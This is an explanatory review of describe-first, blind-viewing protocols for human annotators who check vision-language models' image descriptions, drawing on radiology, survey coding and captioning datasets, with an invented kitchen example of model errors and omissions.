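# Describing an image before reading the model's text: blind-viewing protocols for checking vision-language models

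## What does checking a model's account of an image involve, and why might the order of viewing matter?

A vision-language model takes images or video as input and writes text about them, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a long description. Parts of the text are often wrong, so developers pay annotators to compare it with the image. In the usual design, text-visible checking, the annotator sees the image and the text together. In a describe-first protocol, the annotator first looks at the image with the text hidden, which is called blind viewing, and records a description or labels before making the comparison. Few experiments have tested describe-first protocols on model-written text, so much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as radiology and survey coding.

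In an invented example, a model describes a photograph of a kitchen in ten claims, each a single checkable statement. Eight are true. The cabinets are white, there is a window above the sink, the cup is red, the cup is to the left of the sink, a cutting board is on the counter, a small knife is on the board, a loaf of bread is behind it, and a kettle is on the stove. The other two claims are false, meaning that the image contradicts them or does not support them. The description includes a toaster in the dark corner beside the refrigerator, where the photograph shows only shadow, and four chairs at the table, where there are three. There is also an omission, which is something that matters but that the description leaves out. The front burner is lit, and a dish towel is hanging against it.

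### The annotator's task

Current models still make mistakes of this sort. They show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about images, including counting questions, that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause and traces 53% of them to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Those are shares of failures on a visual reasoning test, not error rates for ordinary descriptions. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring such a rate in *HalDec-Bench*. Their annotators found an error in 6.5% of the sentences that GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrote about images, and in 26.6% of those from an older captioning model, ShareGPT. The kitchen description, with two false claims in ten, would fall between them, though the comparison is rough because a sentence can hold several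 claims.

Annotators' tasks vary from project to project. Saito and colleagues had theirs mark each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, using "unknown" for things like smells or objects too small to make out. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three annotators per answer mark the exact words that the image does not support and label the kind of error. The toaster would be labelled "Invention" and the chairs "Miscounting". The towel on the burner would get no label, because annotators are instructed to check whether the text is true, not whether it covers everything in the image, so they could follow the instructions perfectly and never report the fire hazard.

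Some projects do ask annotators about omissions. In *VCap* (2026), annotators check statements that a caption omits something as well as statements that it gets something wrong, then rank five captions on completeness and other criteria. But a judge model drafts both lists of statements. If it also overlooks the burner, neither list will mention it, and an annotator who notices the burner could take it into account only in the completeness ranking.

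### Where the verdicts go

Accepting a false claim matters because developers build on the verdict, most directly through training data. They often train vision-language models on captions written by another model, and use automatic detectors to remove the bad ones. Those detectors are judged against human verdicts like those of Saito and colleagues. If an annotator accepts the toaster, a detector that correctly flags it is marked wrong, and a caption that mentions it is more likely to stay in the training set. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a cycle in which errors that people let through become part of the next generation of models.

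Preference labels work differently. Here the annotator compares two answers about the same image and picks the better one, and developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) does this for invented objects with the standard Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer $y^+$ to the rejected answer $y^-$ is

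$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}$$

and training adjusts the scores so that this probability rises for the pairs in the data. Now suppose the annotator prefers the kitchen description with the toaster to a plainer one without it, because it seems richer in detail. Training widens the gap in favour of the toaster. In reward-guided decoding the damage then spreads, since the describing model drafts several candidates for each next sentence and keeps the one with the highest combined reward.

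A model could rank well on a benchmark and still have this problem. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on separate halves of the same set of altered captions. The two models tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging invented content. This is evidence that the choice of comparisons matters a good deal. Neither model was trained on human preference labels, so the result is not direct evidence about annotators' mistakes.

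Benchmarks also depend on human judgments. POPE, a widely used test, asks models whether a named object is in a photograph and takes its answers from older human labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled all 500 of its images. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, against 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" questions. With the corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 on the main score, averaged over the test's three versions, dropped to tenth, and the one that had ranked twelfth rose to second. Corrections do not always change rankings this much. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-annotates four image sets, finds that the main label error is missing objects, and reports that scores change while the order of the models stays largely the same. The faulty labels in these two studies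 did not come from people reading a model's text, but they show how wrong labels can affect benchmark results.

### How reading first could mislead

An annotator who has read the model's description tends to check the places it mentions, such as the counter, the dark corner and the table, and may miss the burner, which it leaves out. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, measured a similar effect with 163 people who searched for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. For some of them, a red circle marked one of the letters. When the circle was usually right (on the T in 75% of the displays that had one), people found 89% of the circled Ts, but only 42% of the Ts when the circle was on another letter. People who never saw circles found 63%. When the circle was right only 25% of the time, people found 62% of the Ts despite a misplaced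 circle, so it did no measurable harm. Misplaced circles thus reduced detection only when the circles were usually right, which is a concern for anyone checking a model that is right in eight claims out of ten. However, finding a letter with the help of a circle is very different from checking a written description against a photograph of a kitchen, so the result may not carry over.

Studies of radiologists' eye movements disagree on whether marking one spot makes readers neglect the rest of the image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded three radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without boxes that they believed were AI output. With the boxes, the radiologists looked at the marked spot 1.3 seconds sooner, and the share of the lungs they looked over rose by about 10 percentage points. A mammography study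 that Matsumoto and colleagues cite found the opposite, with less of the breast inspected when AI marks were present. In the X-ray study, every reader did the session with boxes first, so the effect of the boxes is hard to separate from the effect of the order. Its main analysis also covers only boxes that were correct.

People doing a narrow task can miss large objects. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans, one of which contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. About 83% of them missed it. The experiment did not involve AI, and the radiologists missed the gorilla because they were looking for something else, not because they were careless. Someone verifying ten claims about an image is likewise doing ten narrow searches, and may miss a burning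 towel if none of the claims mentions it.

The text can also influence what people see in an unclear part of the image. The dark corner beside the refrigerator could be many things, but someone who has read the word "toaster" may see a toaster there. Samaha, Boutonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, showed people black-and-white images so degraded that only 11% of attempts to name the object succeeded. With a category word such as "musical instrument" beside the image, 40% did. These hints were all true, so the experiment shows that words can organise what people see, but not whether a false word would do the same. The nearest evidence on false hints is again medical. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), readers looked at brain scans on which an AI system had marked aneurysms that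 were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. It is not obvious which group an annotator looking at kitchens resembles, because most people know kitchen objects well but few have practice in doubting a caption.

Agreeing is also often the least work. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators saw an image, a question and the model's proposed answer, marked the answer correct or incorrect, and supplied a correction where needed. An annotator can accept "four chairs" with one click, but has to count the chairs and type a number to reject it. The annotators agreed with one another on about 98% of items, but everyone judging an item saw the same proposed answer. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality in this situation, because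 a shared suggestion can lead people to make the same mistake.

### Four principles from survey coding

Statistical offices faced this problem long before language models existed. In what survey researchers call dependent verification, one clerk assigns a code to a survey answer and a second clerk reviews it with the first code in view. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, reported that such reviewers miss at least half of the errors, and looked for the mental habits that lead them to do so. Beck and colleagues apply four principles from that work to people who review AI suggestions.

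To save mental effort, people accept suggestions without fully examining them. They also rely on rules of thumb, such as first impressions, instead of judging each case. A reviewer who has confirmed the cabinets, the window and the red cup then checks the remaining claims less carefully. Familiarity with a source, or a sense that it is competent, can outweigh reasoning about what it produced. Fluent prose might make a source seem more competent, though *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. Finally, people expect a system to behave logically, so a reviewer may accept a made-up toaster because a model that noticed a small knife on a cutting board seems unlikely to invent one.

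The principles were originally explanations about clerks and code lists, and they could be wrong about images. Beck and colleagues tested predictions from the first three in an experiment on emissions tables, but they could not derive a testable prediction from the expectation of logic.

### Anchoring, over-reliance and inattention

Annotators can record the same wrong verdict for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose three annotators accept a model's incorrect claim that an image shows four chairs. The first read "four", looked at the table, and saw what could pass for a fourth chair behind the others. This is anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgement. The second counted three but accepted four because the model was probably better at counting. This is over-reliance, accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. The third accepted the claim without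 looking at the table.

Hiding the text is the natural remedy for anchoring, because an annotator who has not read "four" cannot start from it. (The annotator's own first count can also become an anchor, for instance when a hasty "two" survives a second look.) It does much less to prevent over-reliance, because the annotator can still defer to the text once it appears. Residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) judged mammograms, then saw AI output and could revise their judgements. Some changed a rating because the AI output included a finding they had overlooked, which is how the system is meant to work. Others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, and this was the main reason when only their confidence changed. Better remedies for over-reliance are to tell annotators how often the model is wrong,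 or to have someone else compare the count with the text, so that the person who counted never has to defend the count.

Experiments often cannot distinguish anchoring from over-reliance. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating in view. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures would be the same whether the suggestion changed what readers saw (anchoring) or readers deferred to it (over-reliance).

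Inattention has little to do with the model's text. A bored annotator who clicks "correct" without looking will also write a description with little detail under blind viewing, though such a description is easier to spot than a careless click. The usual remedy is supervision. Saito and colleagues checked quality continuously, replaced annotators who fell short, and had qualified reviewers go over the results.

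### What blind viewing gives up

A model's text can mislead annotators, but it can also help them notice details, and blind viewing removes both effects. Lupyan and Spivey (2010), in *Making the Invisible Visible*, found that people were better at detecting a briefly shown letter after hearing a letter name, but only if the name was correct. In the kitchen example, the claim about the small knife directs the annotator's attention to a detail that someone describing the scene unprompted might well overlook.

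In Moher and colleagues' study, reliable circles raised the overall share of targets found from 63% to 78%, but performance dropped to 42% when the circle was in the wrong place. Someone who only wants to find as many things as possible is better off with the circles. An annotator, however, has to catch what the model got wrong or left out, and those are the cases where the circle is in the wrong place. Whether the circles help a project overall depends on how much weight it gives to those cases.

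Showing the computer's help only after people have looked for themselves might keep some of each benefit. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, without more false alarms. Where the marks were correct, however, they missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start. The computer in this study marked one kind of target on scans, whereas a description of a kitchen has no such fixed target.

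A difficulty peculiar to descriptions is that their omissions are ambiguous. If a blind description says "three chairs" and the model's text gives a different number, the two contradict each other. If the description doesn't mention a knife that the model reported, the knife may be absent, or the describer may have left it out. A description's coverage is the share of the true facts about an image that it mentions. When coverage is low, an omission is only weak evidence that an object is absent.

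## What designs have people describe or label the image first, and how does each work?

Describe-first protocols differ in what the annotator records before seeing the model's text and in who or what compares that record with the text. The record can be a free description, a completed checklist or a set of answers to questions. The same annotator, another person or a program can do the comparison. Most of the projects below were building datasets and did not compare ways of checking a model, so they show how a step works in practice but not how many errors it catches.

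In the table, the false claims are the toaster and the fourth chair from the kitchen example, and the omission is the towel hanging against the lit burner.

| Design | What the annotator sees before answering | What the annotator records first | Can it expose the false claims? | Can it expose the omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-visible checking | Photograph and model's text | A verdict on each sentence or claim | Yes | Only with a separate field for omissions |
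| Free description, same-person comparison | Photograph | A description in their own words | Yes, most reliably where the description is specific | Yes, if the annotator described it |
| Checklist before the text | Photograph and a fixed form | An entry on every line | Yes, for anything on the form | Yes, for anything on the form |
| Free description, separate comparison | Photograph | A description that someone else will use | Yes, but silence is ambiguous | Yes, if the describer mentioned it |
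| Neutral questions | Photograph and questions made from the claims | An answer to each question | Yes | Only with extra questions |

### Checking with the text in view

*Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) presents DOCCI-Critique, a large benchmark built by text-visible checking. Fourteen vision-language models each described the same 100 photographs, producing 1,400 descriptions of about seven sentences each. Annotators see the photograph and the whole description with one sentence highlighted, and give that sentence one of four labels. "Entailment" means that the image supports the sentence, "contradiction" that the image conflicts with it, "neutral" that the image does not settle it, and "nothing to assess" that the sentence is filler. Annotators who find a sentence unsupported also write down why. Five paid annotators label each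 sentence independently, and the sentence fails if most of them choose "neutral" or "contradiction". The benchmark contains 10,216 sentence-level judgements.

In the kitchen example, an annotator who reads the sentence about four chairs counts three, picks "contradiction" and types the right number. For the toaster, they might pick "contradiction", or "neutral" if the corner is too dark to tell, and either vote counts against the sentence. The form has no place for omissions, so the annotator can't report that the description leaves out the towel.

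People can catch errors this way. One description in the benchmark listed eight flamingos in a photograph, and all five annotators rejected it. Three counted eleven, one wrote "at least ten", and one wrote only that there seemed to be more. Rejecting a number is easier than supplying one, since an annotator who reads "eight" can stop counting at nine. Someone describing the photograph from scratch would have to count all the flamingos or write something like "a row of flamingos", which would not reveal the mistake.

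Because the benchmark has no field for omissions, a short description loses nothing for what it leaves out, and it has fewer chances to be wrong. mPLUG-Owl3, a small model that averaged only two sentences per photograph, came second of the 14 models by share of descriptions with no errors (71%). Gemini 1.5 Flash came third with 68%, although it wrote almost twelve sentences per photograph and 96% of them were correct. When Gordon and colleagues scored the models by sentence instead, mPLUG-Owl3 dropped to seventh or eighth, depending on how they averaged.

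### Free description, then comparison by the same person

In a same-person comparison, the annotator who described the image then sees the model's text and judges it. Suppose that the annotator in the kitchen example sees only the photograph and writes:

"The kitchen is white, with a window over the sink. There's a red cup next to the sink, and bread and a cutting board on the counter. There's also a table with three chairs. One burner is on, and a towel is hanging right against it."

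After they submit this, the model's description appears next to their own, with the photograph still on the screen. They then check the ten claims. "Four chairs" conflicts with what they wrote, so they count again and mark the claim false. The burner and the towel are in their description but not in the model's, so they report an omission.

The toaster is harder to check because the annotator wrote nothing about the dark corner. They have no earlier answer to compare with the claim, and they now look at the corner just after reading the word "toaster". Wherever the annotator's description has a gap, this design becomes text-visible checking.

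The method therefore depends on getting people to describe a lot. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) collected PixMo-Cap, a set of long image descriptions for training an open model, and wanted no text from existing vision-language models in it. Annotators who wrote their descriptions tended to cover only a few prominent things, typing took a long time, and anyone could paste in an answer from a commercial model, so the project had people speak instead. Deitke and colleagues found that speakers gave far more detail in less time, and each recording was evidence that a person had produced the description.

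At first, three people described each image aloud for at least 60 seconds. The project later switched to one person per image and a 90-second minimum, which was more efficient and, in the researchers' judgement, just as good. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model without access to the image tidied up a single transcript or combined several into one caption. The project covered 712,000 images. Its captions averaged 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a widely used older dataset.

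As they spoke, the annotators also had to answer seven questions about the image, covering their first impression, the objects and their number, any written text, the objects' positions, subtle details, the background, and style and colour. In the kitchen, the question about objects should get them to count the chairs, and the one about the background might get someone to look into the dark corner. No question asks about danger, so they could mention the towel only as a subtle detail.

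PixMo-Cap's annotators did not judge a model's text, so it is evidence about collecting descriptions, not about catching errors. Its proof that a person spoke the description is still valuable for checking, because blind viewing achieves nothing if the annotator is using a chatbot. Having a language model tidy the transcripts is riskier. If one speaker counted three chairs and another counted four, a model that cannot see the photograph cannot tell who was right. A checking project that borrows this method should therefore keep the raw transcripts.

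The successor project, *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), went further in mixing human and machine text. Annotators described short video clips aloud and then summarised the whole video. The project then merged in captions that the earlier Molmo model had written for individual frames, to fill in small details the speakers had missed. This makes sense for training data, but a description made this way would be a poor check on Molmo because it could already include objects the model had hallucinated.

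*Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025) has people annotate each image in turn. The first annotator describes the image aloud from scratch. Later annotators see the image with a merged version of everything recorded so far, and speak only to add missing details and correct errors. This saves them from repeating one another, but only the first annotator views the image blind. A later annotator may read that there are two chairs, for example, before counting them.

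### Rating the captions before describing the images

In *Crossmodal-3600*, Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) had people judge model captions before describing the images, rather than after. They wanted captions in 36 languages for 3,600 photographs, all in the same plain style and not translated from English, because translations tend to sound unnatural.

Bilingual annotators worked in batches of 15 images. They first saw all 15 with a model's English captions and rated each caption from excellent to bad, or marked that they had too little information to rate it. They then saw the images again one at a time, without the captions, and wrote a new caption for each in their other language. For most languages, two people did this independently for each image.

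The rating step was there to teach annotators the style without long instructions. After trials, Thapliyal and colleagues chose a batch size of 15, which they judged large enough to "overwrite" annotators' memory of the exact English wording. As evidence that this worked, they cite details that a translation of the English captions would not contain, such as the number on a racing car in a Spanish caption.

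The viewing was therefore only partly blind. Someone who had rated a caption about a kitchen with a toaster, and then 14 others, would probably have forgotten the wording but could easily remember the toaster. The Spanish example shows that annotators added details of their own, but not that they avoided repeating the model's mistakes. A project using descriptions to find false claims would do better to teach annotators the style with captions of other images.

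### A checklist before the text appears

With a checklist, the annotator fills in a form instead of writing a free description. For a kitchen image, the annotator might count the chairs, note the colour of the cabinets, mark each appliance on a list of common ones as present, absent or "cannot tell", and record whether the stove is on and whether anything flammable is near it. The annotator fills in every line before seeing the model's text.

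A form's main advantage is that it records absence, which a free description leaves ambiguous. If the model mentions a toaster, "toaster: absent" directly contradicts it, and "cannot tell" at least gives a reason to look again. A form also makes comparison easy, because checking "chairs: 3" against "four chairs" needs no interpretation.

The weakness is that the form limits what the check can find. If it has no line about the stove, an annotator can fill it in correctly without mentioning the towel. A final line for anything else that matters would help, though it brings back the problem of coverage. The form can also bias the annotator if someone writes it after reading the model's description, since a line about toasters would pass on the model's suggestion. Writing one form for all kitchens and using it for every model avoids this.

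*Imag-Eval* (2026) used a small version of this design to judge images that models had generated from written prompts, rather than text that models had written about images. For lettering on signs and boards, its 14 annotators transcribed all the text they could see, which helped to catch extra or incorrect wording. For most other skills, they recorded success rates directly. A transcript can reveal an error that nobody thought to ask about, such as an additional word, whereas a score for whether the requested word is there might miss it. The annotators knew which model had made each image because they found the images by looking for the model's name, but a checking project could easily withhold that name.

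### One person describes, another compares

In a separate comparison, the describer never sees the model's text. Another person or a program scores the model's claims against the description, which serves as a reference description. If the describer counts three chairs and the model reports four, the model's text cannot influence the describer to change the count.

*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement for art. Experts from the National Gallery of Art in Washington wrote its reference descriptions for people who cannot see the works. The researchers collected descriptions of 100 works from four vision-language models and recruited 24 art history students to judge the models' descriptions.

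For the detailed judgements, a student looked at the work, read the expert's reference and then read one model's description. The student first highlighted mistakes in the model's description, then highlighted whatever it had left out in the reference. The instructions were to correct small mistakes mentally before looking for omissions, so that one error did not count twice. For example, a student who had marked "four chairs" as a mistake would not also mark the reference's "three chairs" as missing. Each of these judgements took 18 minutes on average. A separate task, choosing the better of two descriptions, took five.

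The student finds false claims by going through the model's text and omissions by going through the reference, including the towel if the describer mentioned it. However, the student is not viewing blind, because they read the model's text with the image in front of them. The word "toaster" can still influence what they see, and if the reference never mentions the burner, they have little reason to look at the stove.

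The comparison can also leave out the image. Ananthram and colleagues wrote a program that breaks each text into objects, attributes and relations, then uses a language model to check whether each piece appears in the other text. If the reference mentions neither the small knife nor the toaster, the program has the same evidence against the true claim and the false one, but a person who can see the photograph can tell which is true.

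All of this assumes that a person wrote the reference without help. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), models drafted and voted on the reference descriptions, which average 770 words, and people then refined them. The annotators reported that the drafts needed little restructuring, but that it was hard to stay vigilant and check fine details. They caught one draft that described the dust behind a racing car's wheels as part of the bodywork. People who make a reference this way are still checking the image with the model's text in view, and any error they miss becomes part of the standard.

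### Questions that leave out the model's answer

The last design turns the model's claims into questions that don't reveal the answers. "There are four chairs at the table" becomes "How many chairs are at the table?", and "The cup is red" becomes "What colour is the cup?" The annotator answers from the photograph without seeing the description, and then someone else, or a program, compares the answers with the claims. If the annotator writes "three" and the model's text has "four", the claim fails.

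This directs annotators to the parts of the image that the claims describe, so an annotator asked what is on the cutting board should mention the knife. The answers are also short and easy to compare.

Claims that something exists are hard to turn into neutral questions. "Is there a toaster in the corner?" gives away the model's answer, and "What colour is the toaster?" is worse because it assumes there is a toaster. "What, if anything, is in the corner beside the refrigerator?" is better, although the annotator can still infer that somebody thought the corner worth asking about. Mixing in questions about other empty places would make that hint less informative. Even the harmless question about the cup assumes there is a cup, so every question needs an option such as "there isn't one".

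Omissions are the bigger gap, because nobody writes a question about something the model's text leaves out, such as the stove. To catch them, the project would have to add a checklist of standard questions to every image, such as whether anything is burning.

Clark and colleagues did something similar on a large scale, but to train a model rather than check one. A language model turned captions from an early version of Molmo2 into more than 650,000 requests to locate things in videos, and annotators found the right frame and clicked on the spot. The requests are not neutral, because they name their targets, but clicking is a useful way to answer. An annotator who clicks on each of three chairs leaves three marks that anyone can inspect afterwards, while one asked to find a toaster that isn't in the video has nothing to click on.

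Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, examined captions that models had written to replace the original text in large training sets. A program split the captions into single claims, and seven unpaid volunteers checked a sample in two steps. They first saw the caption with the image hidden, and judged whether the caption made the claim. Then they saw the image with the caption hidden but the claim still visible, and judged whether the image supported the claim.

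This design is the reverse of describing first, and it addresses a different problem. A program that extracts claims can get them wrong, and a caption shouldn't be blamed for something it never stated. The volunteers confirmed that the caption made the claim in about 95% of the 217 judgements. Hiding the caption in the second step also keeps its fluent prose from making the claim seem more credible. But the claim stays on the screen, so a volunteer checking the kitchen would look into the dark corner with the word "toaster" in front of them, just as in text-visible checking.

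In the second step, the volunteers answered "uncertain" 46 times and "no" only 9 times. The audit therefore shows how often people chose "uncertain" over yes or no, but it has too few rejections to show whether its procedure catches more false claims than another would. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure scores only what a caption states, and that to measure omissions, someone would first have to list what is in the image.

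### The choices that define a protocol

Projects that have people describe the image first can produce very different records, depending largely on whether annotators can change their descriptions after seeing the model's text. Suppose an annotator writes "three chairs", sees the model's "four", and edits the description to match. The file now shows agreement, and nobody can tell that the two answers ever differed. Locking the description when the model's text appears prevents this. It also preserves slips, such as a mistyped number, so the annotator needs somewhere to enter a second answer.

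Storing each annotator's answers from both before and after the model's text appears solves most of the problem. A change from three chairs to four is a reason for someone to look at the photograph again, whereas a change from two to three, when there are three chairs, is an ordinary correction. If a project stores only the final answer, nobody can tell whether an annotator gave in to the model or agreed with it all along. The annotators' reasons are also worth keeping. Gordon and colleagues stored every annotator's written explanation alongside the majority verdict, so readers can see that the people who rejected a count of eight flamingos had not all counted eleven.

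Who should compare the description with the model's text depends on which error matters most to the project. When the description omits something the model mentions, only the describer knows whether they checked that part of the image and saw nothing or never looked there. But they may defend their own description or defer to the model's. A second person has no description to defend, but they have to check the image after reading the model's claim, which may influence what they see. A program won't defend one description or defer to the other, but if it compares only the two texts, it can't check claims about anything the description leaves out.

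These designs also need a way to settle disagreements. DOCCI-Critique uses a majority vote, which works best when the voters make different mistakes. Voting helps less when an image confuses everyone, as happened in *Imag-Eval* with generated pictures that blended humans and cats. The alternative is an adjudicator, a person who chooses between two conflicting answers. Ideally, the adjudicator sees the photograph and both answers, such as "three" and "four", without knowing which came from the model. Oh and colleagues similarly hid the captioning model's identity and the automatic judges' verdicts from their volunteers.

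Anyone can check the number of chairs by counting them, but the corner may be too dark to tell whether it contains a toaster. Oh and colleagues would count the toaster as "uncertain", separately from both "yes" and "no". DOCCI-Critique combines "neutral" with "contradiction" in its final verdict, so the toaster would count as an error. That is reasonable if a model should only describe what people can see, but the final verdict no longer distinguishes a toaster that might be there from one that definitely is not.

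## Do people describe images better from scratch or from a model's draft?

In a describe-first protocol, people write their descriptions from scratch. They could instead correct a model's draft, which saves typing and may remind them of things they would have left out. The two studies closest to the subject have conflicting results on which method produces better descriptions. Both are about alt text, the description of an image that screen readers read aloud to people who cannot see it.

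Both studies measured the quality of the finished text, which is what matters to someone collecting captions, but a describe-first protocol also requires a description that the model has not influenced. Suppose an annotator edits the kitchen description by adding the towel beside the lit burner but leaves the toaster in. The result is better than the draft, and perhaps better than anything the annotator would have written alone, but nobody could use it to discover that the image contains no toaster.

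### Starting from PowerPoint's automatic text

In *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) had 12 sighted Microsoft employees describe images, most of them from the employees' own slides. Each person wrote alt text for two of the images twice, first in an empty box and then in a box that already held PowerPoint's automatic text. Two of the researchers scored every text from 1 (irrelevant or inaccurate) to 4 (almost everything described), and a third scored the 30% on which they disagreed. Texts written from scratch averaged 2.96, and those that began as automatic text averaged 2.38. The difference was statistically significant across the 24 pairs, and starting from the automatic text never improved the score.

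One photograph shows a young person sitting at a table with an espresso. PowerPoint's automatic text for it was "A person sitting on a table". One participant, writing from scratch, described a young lady sitting at a coffee table and mentioned her curly hair, her glasses, the cup and the hand supporting her head. When the same participant later started from PowerPoint's text, they wrote only that a young female person was sitting on a table and smiling at the camera, leaving in the error they had avoided the first time.

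In a separate task, participants marked automatic texts as acceptable or unacceptable, which is close to ordinary checking with the text visible. Eight of the 11 who did this task accepted a sentence that wrongly described a person as sitting on a table. Some participants said they expected little of automatic text, so a few may have noticed the mistake and let it pass. All the screen-reader users in the study rejected the sentence.

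Mack and colleagues think that people treated the automatic text as a standard to meet. One participant explained that the automatic texts were single sentences, so there was no expectation to write more. Another wrote more vaguely because the automatic text lacked detail. Eight of the 12 participants still preferred having the automatic text, though most of those who commented on its quality placed it between "usually unhelpful" and "totally wrong". A project that chooses a method by asking annotators which they like could therefore easily choose the worse one.

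This was a small study at one company, and the researchers did the scoring themselves. The blank box always came first, so participants may have been tired of describing the same picture by the time they saw the automatic text, although having already looked at it closely should have helped them. The main reason to doubt that the result still holds is that the captioning system gave people six words to start from, while current models write whole paragraphs.

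### Starting from ChatGPT's text

*How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model and harder images. The 12 participants worked in university disability offices, where writing alt text for students is part of the job. The images were figures from research papers on human-computer interaction (HCI), a field in which participants rated their own knowledge at 2.09 out of 5 on average.

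Each participant first worked alone to describe four figures from one paper, then described four from another paper with ChatGPT-4o, which also received the full paper. Some people ran out of time when working alone, so the researchers dropped four of the 16 figures. For each of the other 12, they scored all six texts and picked one written alone and one written with ChatGPT. Eleven HCI experts then rated these 24 texts without knowing how participants had produced them.

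| Experts' average rating, out of 5 | Written alone | Written with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.73 | 4.27 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Effectiveness | 3.17 | 4.15 |
| Descriptiveness | 3.16 | 4.15 |

With ChatGPT, everyone finished their four figures within 20 minutes. Without it, everyone used the full 50 minutes, and two people did not finish.

The participants did little editing. About 65% of their exchanges with ChatGPT asked it to write the text, and fewer than 10% asked for improvements. One participant said ChatGPT described some images so well that they did not feel like adding anything. The experts were therefore comparing people's writing with something close to the model's own. They also found mistakes the participants had missed. One text put all the devices in a classroom diagram at the centre of the groups of desks, when some were at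 the far end. The expert who noticed thought it looked like an AI mistake that the human author should have corrected.

The participants' lack of subject knowledge probably explains part of ChatGPT's advantage. They complained of being overwhelmed by unfamiliar terms, and the texts written with ChatGPT were clearly better for the most complex figures. But the texts written with ChatGPT also scored higher on most measures for the two simple figures, which need hardly any expertise. For the four figures of medium difficulty, the texts that people wrote alone were slightly more accurate (4.43 against 4.27), a difference Raees and colleagues attributed to chance. None of the writers knew the field, so the study cannot show whether experts would also write better descriptions with ChatGPT.

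Another explanation that fits both studies is that people's finished texts stayed close to the draft they were given. PowerPoint's drafts were short, and people who started from them wrote less than they did alone. With ChatGPT, descriptions averaged 141 words, against 104 without it. If people tend to stay close to the draft, their descriptions would get worse with a poor draft and better with a good one, whatever they know about the subject. Some of the draft's mistakes would remain in either case, as the person on the table and the misplaced devices did.

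### Criticising the draft instead of editing it

The best case for showing people a draft is CHAI (Critique-based Human-AI Oversight), a method for captioning videos that Cen, Li and colleagues present in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026). The clips last about six seconds, and the captions run to around 400 words on the subjects, the scene, the motion, the spatial layout and the camera work. CHAI has five steps:

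1. Annotators label the video's "primitives", which are precisely defined visual features such as camera shake, shot size and point of view. There are about 200 of them.
2. A vision-language model drafts a caption using these labels.
3. An annotator checks the draft against the video and writes a critique that explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption to follow the critique.
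5. The annotator revises the critique, if necessary, until the caption is accurate.

A reviewer then checks the result, and both annotators and reviewers earn bonuses for accuracy.

In one published example, the draft describes three figure skaters. In a critique, the annotator corrects the number to four, and also corrects the colour of one skater's top and the direction she moves. The rewritten caption has four skaters, but it also changes the number of white stripes on the first skater's leggings from two to three, which the critique had not mentioned. The new number may well be right, but an annotator who uses this method has to reread the entire caption, including the parts they had already approved.

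In a user study in Appendix A of Cen and colleagues' paper, the project's best annotators rated samples from eight existing datasets and three sets of captions for the project's own videos on a scale from 1 to 5. Captions that crowdworkers wrote from scratch averaged 3.2 overall, the model's drafts 3.9 and the final CHAI captions 5.0. The gap was widest for spatial layout, where the scores were 2.4, 3.4 and 5.0 respectively. Cen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that CHAI is more accurate and efficient than editing captions by hand, but the appendix reports ratings of finished captions and includes no group that edited the same drafts by hand.

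A score of 5 means that the caption needs no changes. Since CHAI's annotators and reviewers revise each caption until they find nothing left to change, a near-perfect score from the same pool of annotators is almost guaranteed. The crowdworkers had no draft, but they also had no training or labels, and were told only to "describe the subject, background, motion, and camera in detail". Trained annotators never wrote captions with the draft hidden. The ratings therefore show that training, labels, drafts and reviews together beat untrained people writing from scratch, but not how much the draft contributed.

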